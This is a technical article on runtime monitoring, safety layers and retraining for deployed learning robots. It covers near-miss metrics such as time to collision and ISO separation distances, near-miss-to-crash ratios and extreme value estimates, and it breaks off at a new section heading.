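# Runtime monitoring, near-miss records and retraining in deployed learning robots

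## How a deployed robot can learn from close calls

In runtime monitoring, software measures a robot's safety while the robot works. If the robot's behaviour is learned from data, its operator can also record events that came close to harm, retrain the robot's software on them, and release the update to every robot of the same type. Monitoring continues on the updated robots, so the process repeats. Robots that could use this process already work among people. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports that the company's robotaxis have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Constantin's *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (2026) cites Nomagic's figure that a learned model halved the human interventions its warehouse robots caused. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid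 robots* (2026) describes a four-year warehouse plan that depends on successful trials.

### Learned policies and the limits of testing

A learned policy is a trained model that turns a robot's sensor readings and instructions into actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes how these policies are usually trained for robot arms. Human operators demonstrate tasks such as folding clothes or making coffee, and a neural network learns to imitate them by mapping camera images and other readings to control targets. Many such policies output a short sequence of actions at a time. The robot carries out the first few, takes new readings and computes a new sequence. A small error therefore changes the readings used for the next sequence, so errors can compound.

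An engineer cannot search a learned model for the line of code that makes the robot brake for people. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) points out that machine learning leaves safety engineers with no written requirements to test against and little insight into the design. A policy can also fail when conditions change, and Agia lists examples such as object shape, position, lighting and the wording of an instruction.

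Testing for longer may not be enough, as Koopman's slides explain. Suppose a self-driving car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its developer tests it for a billion miles and fixes every fault that turns up. How much safer the car becomes depends on how many different kinds of surprise make up that rate.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
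| Miles between occurrences of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Average occurrences of each kind during the test | 10 | 0.01 |
| Share of kinds the test brings up | nearly all | about 1% |
| Miles between surprises after the fixes | far more than 1 million | 1.01 million |

If occurrences are independent, a test of $M$ miles has a chance of $e^{-M/m}$ of missing a kind of event that occurs every $m$ miles on average. This chance is about 1 in 22,000 in the case with few kinds of event and 99% in the case with many. In the second case, the developer gains almost nothing from driving a billion miles and fixing about a thousand faults.

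Koopman made these numbers up to illustrate the mechanism. A developer can get some idea of which column applies by tracking how often the same faults recur in testing. If almost every fault is new, most have yet to be found. A warehouse is more controlled than a public road, so a robot there may well face fewer kinds of surprises.

Simulation helps, though people disagree about how much. Waymo accepts that it can't find every edge case on the road, and uses simulated traffic that reacts to the car to bring up rare events before a real car meets them. Koopman objects in his slides that simulation only tests things somebody has thought of. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* points out that random testing can also use almost all its resources on safe, uninformative cases.

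### Edge cases and distribution shift

An edge case is a situation that the training data cover poorly or not at all, even if it is common in the world. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* describes an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, which is common on building sites, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. An edge case can also be a new combination of ordinary things. A stop sign on a fixed post with a pedestrian leaning on it calls for a different response from a stop sign on a pole held by a construction worker.

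Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained or calibrated on and those it is now used in. Koopman's example is a car trained only on sunny days that starts to drive in the rain. Distribution shift overlaps with the idea of an edge case, but it is a change in the overall mix of situations rather than a single situation. In a warehouse, a worker crouching behind a pallet might be an edge case, and new lighting throughout the building would be a distribution shift. The shift need not be obvious to people. Agia warns that even minor changes may push a policy outside the range where its training supports reliable behaviour.

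Koopman gives two reasons not to play down an embarrassing incident by calling it an edge case, as companies sometimes do. Risk depends on severity as well as frequency, so a rare event that could kill someone still needs handling. There are also so many different rare events that their combined risk is too large to ignore. The same reasoning applies to events in which nobody was hurt because, in Koopman's words, "Getting lucky doesn't scale." A fleet that drives a hundred times as far will meet the same situation about a hundred times as often, and in some of those cases someone will be hurt.

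Koopman goes further and says any mistake without an equipment defect is by definition an edge case. This is harder to accept because a term that covers every such mistake after the fact gives an engineer little help in finding the next one. The argument about risk does not depend on this definition.

### A learned policy behind a safety layer

If testing cannot find every fault in advance, something has to limit the damage when a fault appears. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) takes this as the reason for adding protection at runtime. The usual layout is older than modern robot learning. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces it to a scheme called Simplex, which engineers first used to try out new controllers on safety-critical machines. It has three parts:

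- a high-performance controller that nobody has proved safe, which here is the learned policy;
- a simple safe controller, which supplies the fallback;
- a runtime monitor, which decides which of the two is in charge.

A fallback is the simpler behaviour a robot switches to when a monitor raises an alarm, such as slowing, stopping, retreating or asking a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) also describes safety filters that, instead of switching, alter the policy's command just enough to keep the machine within its safety limits.

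A robot's safety layer can be simple, as it is in mobile warehouse robots. According to MiR's manual page *Field switching and Personnel detection*, laser scanners watch a protective field ahead of the robot, which grows with speed and is larger when the robot carries a load. If an obstacle wider than about 70 millimetres enters the field, the robot stops until the field has been clear for at least two seconds. Simple layers still have gaps, but engineers can find and document them. For example, the manual warns that the fields do not account for people's feet and that workers need safety shoes.

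Fallbacks differ between robots. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Digit 5, a humanoid from Agility Robotics that steers clear of an approaching person, stops, or sits down.

The safety argument can rest on the runtime assurance layer, so a team that retrains often does not need a new argument for each new policy. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out when this holds. The policy must be able to reach the motors only through the layer, and the layer must judge the permitted actions as a set.

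Checking actions one at a time can fail badly. Suppose the layer wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, and the policy keeps offering alternatives until one passes. If every alternative is unsafe and the errors are independent, the chance that one gets through is $1-(1-0.05)^k$ after $k$ attempts: 40% after 10 and 92% after 50. If the layer instead certifies a whole set of actions at each step, with a chance of at most $\bar{\alpha}_t$ that the set contains an unsafe one, then

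$$P(\text{violation within } T \text{ steps}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bar{\alpha}_t + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the risk left over in the design-time proof that the fallback works. The bound holds for any policy, including one swapped in halfway through a run. It is also demanding. At ten decisions a second, an hour contains 36,000 steps, and a risk of one in a million per step already adds up to 3.6%.

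The layer also reduces performance, because a robot can safely run its learned policy only in states from which the fallback can still recover. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) enlarge this set of states by letting a mobile robot choose among several safe controllers as conditions change. Their system stayed safe when they injected faults.

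Some safety layers use AI themselves. Waymo's validation layer is an AI system that checks each trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory cell in which a neural network predicts when something has entered the zones around the robot, and the cell then stops the robot or slows it to 70% of normal speed. The paper presents this monitor as a research prototype without safety certification. A learned layer may catch more than a fixed rule would, but it also brings back some of the uncertainty the layer was meant to remove.

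### One turn of the loop

An example with invented figures, in which a warehouse robot brakes late, shows how monitoring, near-miss records and retraining fit together. The robot is driving along an aisle at 1.5 metres per second when a worker steps out from behind a shelf 1.5 metres ahead and stands still. The policy should apply the brakes within 0.2 seconds, during which the robot travels 0.3 metres. At a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, it then needs $v^2/2a = 0.75$ metres to stop, so it would halt 0.45 metres from the worker.

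This time the policy does not brake. The robot's protective field reaches 1.2 metres ahead at this speed, and after 0.2 seconds the worker is inside it. The monitor raises an alarm and the fallback takes over. The brakes need another 0.2 seconds to engage, and the robot stops 0.15 metres short of the worker.

Nobody is hurt and the pallet arrives, so a log of completed deliveries would count the run as a success. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) caution against treating task success as direct evidence of safety. The robot therefore saves the sensor readings, the policy's proposed actions and the time of the alarm. A reviewer decides whether the event was a near miss, meaning it caused no harm but could have if circumstances had differed slightly. Operators apply different tests for this, but here one more step by the worker would have been enough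 to cause harm.

The reviewer then looks for a cause, such as training data in which people mostly walk down the middle of the aisle in full view. In that case, engineers add examples of people emerging from behind shelves and retrain the policy. They test it on both new and old cases because retraining can introduce a regression, meaning a situation that the old software handled safely and the updated software does not. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adopt a new policy only after it improves the skills they retrained it for. That rule would not by itself catch damage to a different skill. If the tests go well, the operator releases the update and reconsiders the robot's safety margin.

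Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the company's version of this loop. An automated critic flags poor driving in the fleet's records, and engineers generate better alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the new software in simulation and reviews its safety before release. Its *Safe to Deploy* (2025) lists twelve acceptance criteria for that review, and the company also applies them when it expands into new areas.

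The loop has a fast part and a slow part. In the fast part, the monitor and the fallback run on one robot and react within milliseconds to tenths of a second. They do not change the policy, so if another worker steps out tomorrow, the robot will brake late again. The slow part consists of recording, review, retraining, testing and release, which take days to months and cover a whole fleet. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which 96 robots pool their records to improve a shared policy, and *Learning While Deploying* (2026) also treats deployment as a continuing source of training data.

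Robots that share a policy share its faults as well as its improvements. After the first close call, every robot in the fleet may brake late in the same situation until the update arrives, and only the fast loop can prevent that fault from causing an injury. Remote human helpers, whom Koopman considers essential to today's robotaxis, respond more slowly than the fast loop but sooner than an update. They may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, which is too slow for a robot 1.5 metres from a worker, though they can help one that has already stopped.

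### Widening and narrowing a margin

A safety margin is the buffer between normal operation and harm, in distance, time, speed, force or permitted operating area. In the warehouse example it is 0.15 metres, the difference between the 1.2-metre field and the 1.05 metres the robot needs to stop once the alarm sounds. Some people use "tightening" a margin to mean adding buffer because they had underestimated a danger, while others use it to mean removing buffer because they had overestimated one. It is clearer to say "widen" for adding buffer and "narrow" for removing it.

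The close call is a reason to widen the 0.15-metre margin, which assumed that the worker would stand still. The robot needs 1.2 seconds to stop after an alarm, and a person walking towards it at one metre per second covers 1.2 metres in that time. Adding the robot's stopping distance brings the separation needed to 2.25 metres. A longer protective field would not have been enough, because the worker appeared only 1.5 metres away. Limiting the robot to half a metre per second would have been enough, since it reduces the separation needed to about 0.72 metres. The operator can set that limit the same day, without waiting for a retrained policy.

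The limit has to apply at every blind shelf end, whether or not anyone is there, because the robot's sensors give the same readings for an empty shelf end and one with a worker hidden behind it. Wan and colleagues prove that when two situations like these produce the same readings but call for different safe decisions, no safety layer can be both highly reliable and highly useful. The operator can accept slower deliveries or add a sensor that covers the blind spot.

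Better measurement can justify a smaller safety distance between a robot and people. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) starts from a common factory setup in which a robot arm stops as soon as anyone crosses a light curtain around it. Engineers can shrink the safety distance if they account for how the arm's braking time varies and assume a limit on how fast a person moves. Systems that also track the person continuously can let the arm keep working with someone about 0.2 metres away. The smaller distance is safe only while the tracking works, so a robot that loses sight of the person must return to the larger one.

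## Measuring danger and deciding what counts as a near miss

The robot in the warehouse example stopped 0.15 metres from a worker, and most reviewers would call that a near miss. A fleet has too many encounters for people to judge each one, so software has to pick out the dangerous ones from measurements of distance, speed and time. The measure and threshold people choose determine which events engineers examine, what goes into the training data and whether an update appears to have helped.

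### Time to collision, post-encroachment time and required deceleration

Several common measures come from research on road traffic. Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before two objects touch if neither changes speed or direction. It equals the gap $d$ divided by the closing speed $v_c$:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_c}.$$

When the worker stepped out, the robot was 1.5 metres away and moving at 1.5 metres per second, so the time to collision (TTC) was one second. The TTC had fallen to 0.8 seconds when the alarm sounded. It kept falling after the brakes engaged, reached a minimum of about 0.45 seconds when the robot was 0.3 metres from the worker, and then rose as the robot came to a halt. A log that stores only the TTC at the alarm would make the event look less dangerous than it was.

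TTC can also miss danger completely. If a robot drives beside a person at the same speed, 5 centimetres away, the closing speed is zero and the TTC is infinite, yet a small stumble would bring them into contact.

Post-encroachment time (PET) suits paths that cross. It is the time between one party leaving the area where the paths overlap and the other party entering it:

$$\text{PET} = t_{\text{second enters}} - t_{\text{first leaves}}.$$

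If a pedestrian steps out of a robot's lane at 12.0 seconds and the robot reaches that spot at 12.6 seconds, the post-encroachment time (PET) is 0.6 seconds. PET requires no prediction about what either party will do next, but software can compute it only after the event, and only if both parties pass through the same area. In the warehouse example, the worker stayed put and the robot stopped before reaching them, so their encounter has no PET.

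Required deceleration is how hard a robot must brake to stop in time. For an obstacle that is standing still,

$$a_{\text{req}} = \frac{v^2}{2(d - v\,t_b)},$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed and $t_b$ is the delay before the brakes engage. At the alarm, the warehouse robot had a gap of 1.2 metres and a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it needed $1.5^2/(2 \times 0.9) = 1.25$ metres per second squared. Its brakes can deliver 1.5, which means it needed 83% of its braking ability. If the policy had braked on time, the robot would have needed 63%. The percentage is often more useful than the raw figure because a heavy load or a wet floor reduces the braking available.

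Researchers often combine these measures. *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* (Guo, Klauer and colleagues, 2010) analyses the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded about a year of everyday driving around Washington, D.C. The study's software flagged any braking of at least 0.6 g, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. It flagged braking between 0.4 and 0.5 g only if the TTC was four seconds or less and the vehicle ahead was within about 30 metres.

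### The protective separation distance

Engineers of industrial robot arms use a measure that takes account of how the person might move. The protective separation distance is the smallest gap that a moving robot may leave between itself and a person, if the robot has to stop before they touch. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification on robots that work near people:

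$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at $v_h = 1.6$ metres per second while the arm moves towards them at $v_r = 1.0$. The arm takes $T_r = 0.1$ seconds to react and then brakes at constant deceleration for $T_s = 0.3$ seconds.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s)$ | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and brakes | 0.64 m |
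| $S_r = v_r T_r$ | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 m |
| $S_s = \tfrac{1}{2} v_r T_s$ | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand or other body part can intrude before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m for $C$, $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ together |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the person's measured position | |
| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the robot's position | |
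| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 1.09 m |

The formula now has more formal weight than when ISO first published it, because it is part of a binding annex. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot cells, incorporates most of ISO/TS 15066 and covers the separation distance in that annex, Annex L. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace the distance formulas from the older document to the annex. The table uses the older document's notation, so an engineer designing a cell should take the exact terms and default values from Annex L. The standard excludes hazards from the movement of mobile platforms, so it does not set this distance for a robot driving down a warehouse aisle.

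More than half of the 1.09 metres comes from the person's movement. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives 1.6 metres per second as the speed to assume when the person's speed isn't measured. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 because its workspace is small. With the second paper's other values, the required distance is 0.35 metres at 0.8 metres per second and 0.53 metres at 1.6. That paper reports how long its robot spent inside the required distance, so assuming a different walking speed could change the safety record even if the movements were the same.

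The robot's speed affects more than one term in the required separation. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the braking time as $v_r/a_s$ and the braking distance as $v_r^2/2a_s$, where $v_r$ is the robot's speed and $a_s$ is its deceleration. Halving the speed halves the braking time and cuts the braking distance to a quarter. In the worked example, halving the speed reduces the required separation from 1.09 to 0.69 metres.

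The current gap can also be misleading. If the person and the arm in the example are a metre apart when the arm starts to react, they will be only 0.11 metres apart when it stops. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, therefore predict the smallest gap during a worst-case stop, using the person's speed and acceleration. In simulated runs of 15,000 seconds, a standard speed filter slowed the arm to 15% of its normal speed on average, and the arm completed 41 laps of the task. With one of their controllers it completed 994, but this was partly because the controller let it swerve around people, and it strayed far from its planned path.

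Humanoids are harder because their stopping time depends on the balancing policy and where the robot is in its stride. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) calculates how far from a humanoid to place a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it. It uses a simpler formula from another standard, ISO 13855, with speeds of 1.6 metres per second for a walking person and 2.0 for a reaching hand. For the stopping time, the paper uses the longest stop measured, and it presents the result as a bound rather than a certified distance. An update to the balancing policy could lengthen the stop and make the old distance too short. Motion and Mechatronics reports that the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 also covers separation distances that change during operation.

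### Four tests for a near miss

An operator needs a test to decide which measurements to record as near misses. The simplest is whether the gap, time to collision (TTC) or post-encroachment time (PET) fell below a threshold. Software can apply this test consistently across a whole fleet. But it can flag safe events, because people and robots often work close together on purpose, and it can miss dangerous events in which the minimum gap was fairly large.

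Another test for a near miss is whether someone had to take evasive action. In the 100-Car study, a near-crash happens when a vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist or animal has to make a rapid manoeuvre to avoid a crash. The manoeuvre must approach the limits of what the vehicle can do. An older method, the traffic conflict technique, also counts events in which one road user forces another to take evasive action, but it relies on observers whose judgements can differ. For robots, this test wrongly counts hard braking for harmless things, such as a sheet of plastic blowing across the floor. It also leaves out cases in which nobody reacted because nobody noticed the danger.

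The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration defines near misses counterfactually, as incidents that caused no injury or damage but easily could have "given a slight shift in time or position". This comes closest to what people usually mean by the term, but developers need a number for "slight" to apply it in software. They could, for example, replay the event in simulation with the timing shifted by up to a second earlier or later and check whether any version ends in a collision.

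An operator can also count any breach of a safety rule, whether or not anyone was close. A robotaxi that illegally passes a stopped school bus has broken a rule even if no child is crossing. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a case in which slower reactions, weaker braking and sensing uncertainty raise the required distance to about 2.86 metres, so a gap of 2.0 metres is a breach even though it looks generous. Breaches are useful warnings, but counting them is only as good as the rules, and many breaches would have been harmless.

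These tests can disagree about a single event. Suppose a delivery robot passes a blind shelf end at 1.0 metre per second, where the speed limit is 0.5. A worker walking at 1.6 metres per second comes out from behind the shelf at a right angle to the robot's path and enters the robot's lane 0.8 seconds after the robot has left it. Neither detects the other, and the smallest gap between them is 0.68 metres.

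| Test | Threshold | What happened | Near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Gap under 0.5 m | 0.68 m | No |
| Evasive action | Hard braking or swerving by either party | None | No |
| Counterfactual | Collision if the worker's timing shifts by up to 1 s | Collision if the worker is 1 s earlier | Yes |
| Rule breach | Over 0.5 m/s at a shelf end | 1.0 m/s | Yes |

The answers depend on the thresholds as well as on which test is used. A one-metre limit on closeness would change the first answer from "no" to "yes", and a half-second limit on timing would change the counterfactual answer from "yes" to "no".

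For this event the counterfactual test seems the most informative, because only lucky timing kept the two apart. An operator can also use it to score the event by the share of timing shifts that end in a collision. If the robot is 1.2 metres long and nobody reacts, the two collide whenever the worker is between 0.8 and 2 seconds earlier, which is 30% of all shifts up to two seconds earlier or later. The score depends on the simulator, and will be too low if the simulated robot detects and brakes for workers whom the real one would fail to see.

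Engineers can later change the test or threshold for a near miss and recount old events if the records keep the smallest gap, the braking, the replay score and any rule breached. A "near miss" label alone does not hold enough information for a recount.

### Why thresholds for cars do not suit robot arms

A threshold that works for cars can be useless for slower machines. The warehouse robot's hardest braking is about 0.15 g, so it could never reach the 100-Car study's trigger of 0.6 g. A four-second limit on time to collision (TTC) would trigger too often, because at 1.5 metres per second the robot would cross it whenever a stationary object was less than six metres ahead in its path.

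Robot arms raise a further difficulty because they have to touch things. A gripper approaching a part at 0.25 metres per second has a time to collision (TTC) of 0.4 seconds when it is 10 centimetres away, and it is supposed to touch the part. A closeness test would record a near miss every time the arm picked something up. Software therefore has to distinguish people from parts, and planned contact from unplanned contact, before closeness is a useful sign of danger.

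Some arms may also touch people. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains the two main approaches. Under speed and separation monitoring, the arm must keep the protective distance. Under power and force limiting, it may make contact while moving, provided that the energy it transfers stays below a limit for the part of the body involved. If that body part behaves like a spring with stiffness $k$ and can safely take a force $F_{\max}$, the energy limit is $F_{\max}^2/2k$. Setting it equal to the energy of the collision gives a speed limit:

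$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_r} + \frac{1}{m_h}\right)^{-1},$$

where $m_r$ and $m_h$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part. With invented values of 100 newtons, 50,000 newtons per metre and four kilograms for each mass, the limit is about 0.32 metres per second.

For an arm like this, force is a better basis for a near-miss test than distance. A touch of 10 newtons is part of normal work, but an unplanned contact of 90 newtons is close to the limit even if it hurts nobody. Hartmann and colleagues note that the current standard covers 29 regions of the body, with separate values for brief impacts and for contact that traps a body part. ISO labels the annex containing these values informative, meaning it offers guidance.

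Danger also depends on what the robot is carrying. ISO contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The same gap or light touch could be dangerous with the bolt but trivial with the tissues, so a single threshold for everything an arm picks up would be a poor test.

### Do near misses predict harm?

Operators care about near misses largely because injuries are too rare to learn from quickly. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) argue that if near misses are much more common than losses, fixing the causes of near misses can build confidence faster than losses occur. This works only if near misses and losses have similar causes.

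The 100-Car study provides some of the best evidence on how near-crashes relate to crashes because it recorded both in the same cars over the same period. It found 69 crashes with complete data and 761 near-crashes, a ratio of about 11 near-crashes to each crash. Guo and colleagues found that each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with a 23% higher crash rate. They found no contributing factor that appeared in crashes but never in near-crashes. The ratio of near-crashes to crashes did not differ significantly with weather, lighting, age or gender, but it did differ with traffic density, road surface and whether the road was straight or curved.

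Most of these crashes were minor. Police reports recorded an injury or airbag deployment in only five, while 36 were low-force contacts or tyre strikes. The study recorded no crashes and only six near-crashes with pedestrians. It therefore gives little direct evidence about serious injuries or about people on foot, who matter most for warehouse robots and humanoids.

Drivers also failed to react more often in crashes (23 of 68, or 34%) than in near-crashes (37 of 760, or 5%). In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they failed to react in 9 of 14 crashes and in none of 377 near-crashes. The difference follows partly from the definition of a near-crash, which requires somebody to take evasive action.

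Guo and colleagues argue that researchers can still use near-crashes to study risk factors despite the difference, because a driver's reaction is not a risk factor in their analysis. This argument applies less well to robots, because a failure to react is often the fault engineers need to find, and a collection of near misses in which the robot braked successfully will contain few examples of it.

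Combining crashes with near-crashes can also hide a real danger. Guo and colleagues show this with hypothetical data on distracted driving. They use the odds ratio, which divides the odds of distraction in crashes by the odds in ordinary driving. A value of 1 would mean distraction makes no difference.

| Events included | Near-crashes per crash | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
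| 15 crashes | None | 4.00 | 1.35 to 11.79 |
| 15 crashes and 45 near-crashes | 3, with or without distraction | 4.00 | 2.13 to 7.52 |
| 15 crashes and 45 near-crashes | 1.5 with distraction, 6 without | 1.43 | 0.77 to 2.63 |

If the ratio of near-crashes to crashes is constant, adding near-crashes makes the estimate more precise without changing it. But if distraction makes drivers less able to avoid a crash, distracted drivers have fewer near-crashes for each crash, and the combined data make distraction look much less dangerous. With the numbers in the last row, a researcher could no longer conclude that distraction is dangerous.

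In the real data, the combined estimates were always lower than those from crashes alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that any factor that still stands out is probably at least as dangerous as it looks. The made-up example also shows that a factor can be dangerous without standing out.

The later paper *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* combines manual severity ratings with machine-learning models and finds near-crashes useful for events of high and moderate severity. This gives robot operators a reason to grade near misses by severity instead of adding them all together.

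### The dispute over fixed ratios

Safety managers have long tried to predict serious events from counts of minor ones. The best-known attempt is Heinrich's triangle, named after the industrial safety writer Herbert Heinrich, which gives a ratio of 300 unsafe acts to 29 minor injuries to one major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird published different figures from industrial accident reports, with 600 near misses for every serious injury. If such a ratio were fixed, an operator could estimate the number of serious injuries by dividing the number of near misses by it.

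The 100-Car data show how much the ratio can vary with the type of conflict.

| Type of conflict | Crashes | Near-crashes | Near-crashes per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Following vehicle | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 6 | No estimate |

Some of these counts are very small, and the figure of 115 is based on a single crash. Even so, dividing every near-crash total by the overall ratio of 11 would give very inaccurate estimates. It would predict about 35 crashes with vehicles ahead, where the study found 15, and about four single-vehicle crashes, where it found 24. The ratio also depends on how a near miss is defined. Guo and colleagues cite simulation studies with about 20,000 traffic conflicts for every real crash, a ratio that is so high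 because those studies counted much milder events.

The dispute is also about whether preventing minor events prevents serious ones. In 2011 the safety consultant Fred Manuele argued that it often does not, citing US insurance figures in which the number of small injury claims had fallen much faster than the number of large ones. Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody has been able to check them.

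Defenders of the triangle can reply that it was meant for events with a common cause. Guo and colleagues agree that this is the key assumption and illustrate it with a workplace where a machine injures people's hands and objects sometimes fall from the roof. A guard on the machine would prevent many hand injuries but no deaths from falling objects. Similarly, a warehouse operator might halve its near misses by stopping robots from brushing against shelves, without changing how often they fail to detect a person.

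A ratio of near misses to collisions can still help within a narrow category, if the operator measures it for the same robot and type of conflict, using the same definition of a near miss. The operator needs to recheck it after an update, because new software can change how often a close call becomes a collision.

### Extrapolating from small gaps to contact

Extreme value theory can be used to estimate collisions without assuming a fixed ratio. It is a branch of statistics for events more extreme than most or all of those on record. Hydrologists use it with a few decades of measurements to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood. For a robot, the aim is to use the pattern of gaps that came close to zero to estimate how often a gap will reach zero.

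The operator first records the smallest gap in each encounter and keeps those below a threshold $u$, such as half a metre. For each one, the operator calculates $y$, the amount by which the gap fell below the threshold. A gap of 0.3 metres has $y = 0.2$, and contact corresponds to $y = u$. If the threshold is low enough, and the encounters are independent and similar in kind, these values should approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

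$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the scale, and $\xi$ sets how quickly larger values become rare. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes $e^{-y/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is negative, $y$ has an upper limit. The operator estimates both numbers from the data and calculates the probability at $y = u$.

Suppose a fleet has 1,000 encounters a year with gaps under half a metre, and $\sigma$ is 0.1 metres. The expected number of contacts depends heavily on $\xi$.

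| Value of $\xi$ | Chance of contact in one such encounter | Expected contacts a year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 0 | 0.7% | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 17 |

With 100 encounters, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.1, so the same data could be consistent with one contact a year or with 17. More data would narrow the range, but only if the robot's software stays the same while the operator collects them.

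More data will not help if contacts and small gaps have different causes. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* applied extreme value methods to the 100-Car data. For events in which a car struck or nearly struck the vehicle in front, it found a severe discrepancy between crashes and near-crashes. Differences in how drivers reacted probably explain this. Every driver in the near-crashes reacted, and the remaining gap depended on how soon and how hard they braked. In most of the crashes, the driver did not react, so there was no braking that could have left a small gap.

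Robots sometimes detect a person late and stop close to them, and sometimes never detect the person. Data on the late stops might lead to an estimate of one contact a year. If 50,000 people a year step into the robots' paths, the robots miss one in 10,000 of them, and none of the undetected people gets out of the way, missed detections add five contacts a year. The operator has to estimate missed detections separately, because collecting more data on late stops won't capture them.

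### Near misses that leave no record

Missed detections also make the counts unreliable. If a robot's sensors never detect a person, its software can't calculate a gap or TTC and won't brake for them. In the example of the worker at the blind shelf end, the robot's own log would show that it was driving too fast, but not that anyone was there.

This means that the number of recorded near misses can fall even as robots become less safe. Suppose robots pass dangerously close to people 100 times a month and detect the person in 60 of those cases. If better cameras raise detections to 90, the number of recorded near misses rises by 50% although the danger is unchanged. If a different update cuts detections to 30, the number halves although the robots have become less safe, so an operator who judged updates by this number would prefer that update to the better cameras.

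A second source of information can reveal the difference. In experiments, Parma and colleagues tracked people with a stereo camera and checked their positions with a separate radar-camera sensor. The 100-Car study gave drivers a button for reporting dangerous events, which could catch those that the automatic triggers missed. A warehouse could use ceiling cameras on a sample of aisles and compare the people they detect with those in the robots' logs. It could also let workers report close calls, since a person may see a robot that has failed to detect them.

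Sensor coverage can also vary within a fleet. Only about 20% of the cars in the 100-Car study had sensors for obstacles at the side. It is risky to compare near-miss counts between robots with different sensors, or between old and new versions of the same sensor, unless the operator knows how many near misses each sensor fails to detect.

### How people interpret a near miss

People can draw the wrong conclusion even from a well-recorded near miss. Because the robot stopped and nobody was hurt, a manager may take the event as evidence that the safety system works. That is sometimes partly right, as in the warehouse example, where the monitor and the fallback worked, but the learned policy failed and it was luck that the worker stood still.

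The decision researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this tendency in experiments published in 2008. Participants read about a manager who had skipped checks under time pressure on an uncrewed space mission. In one version, the mission succeeded without trouble. In another, a design flaw caused a problem and only chance saved the mission. In a third, the flaw led to failure. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the one whose mission went smoothly, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

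In another of their experiments, participants decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a forecast storm. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged were more willing to drive on, even though everyone received the same estimate of the chance of damage. The near misses seem to have made the same risk feel smaller.

When the risk is uncertain, surviving earlier storms can be evidence that it is lower. A robot that has passed a thousand people safely is probably less dangerous than one with no record. In the rover experiment, however, participants knew the probability of damage, so a few lucky trips gave them little reason to take more risk.

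The way an operator describes an event may affect the response. Dillon and Tinsley, in later experiments with Matthew Cronin, found that people became more cautious when a near miss looked like harm that had almost happened, and less cautious when it looked like a disaster avoided. An operator could accurately report the same event as "the robot stopped successfully after an obstacle alert" or as "the robot failed to brake and would have hit the worker if they had taken one more step". The second report gives a reviewer a better reason to look for the cause.

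## Detecting that a learned policy is about to fail

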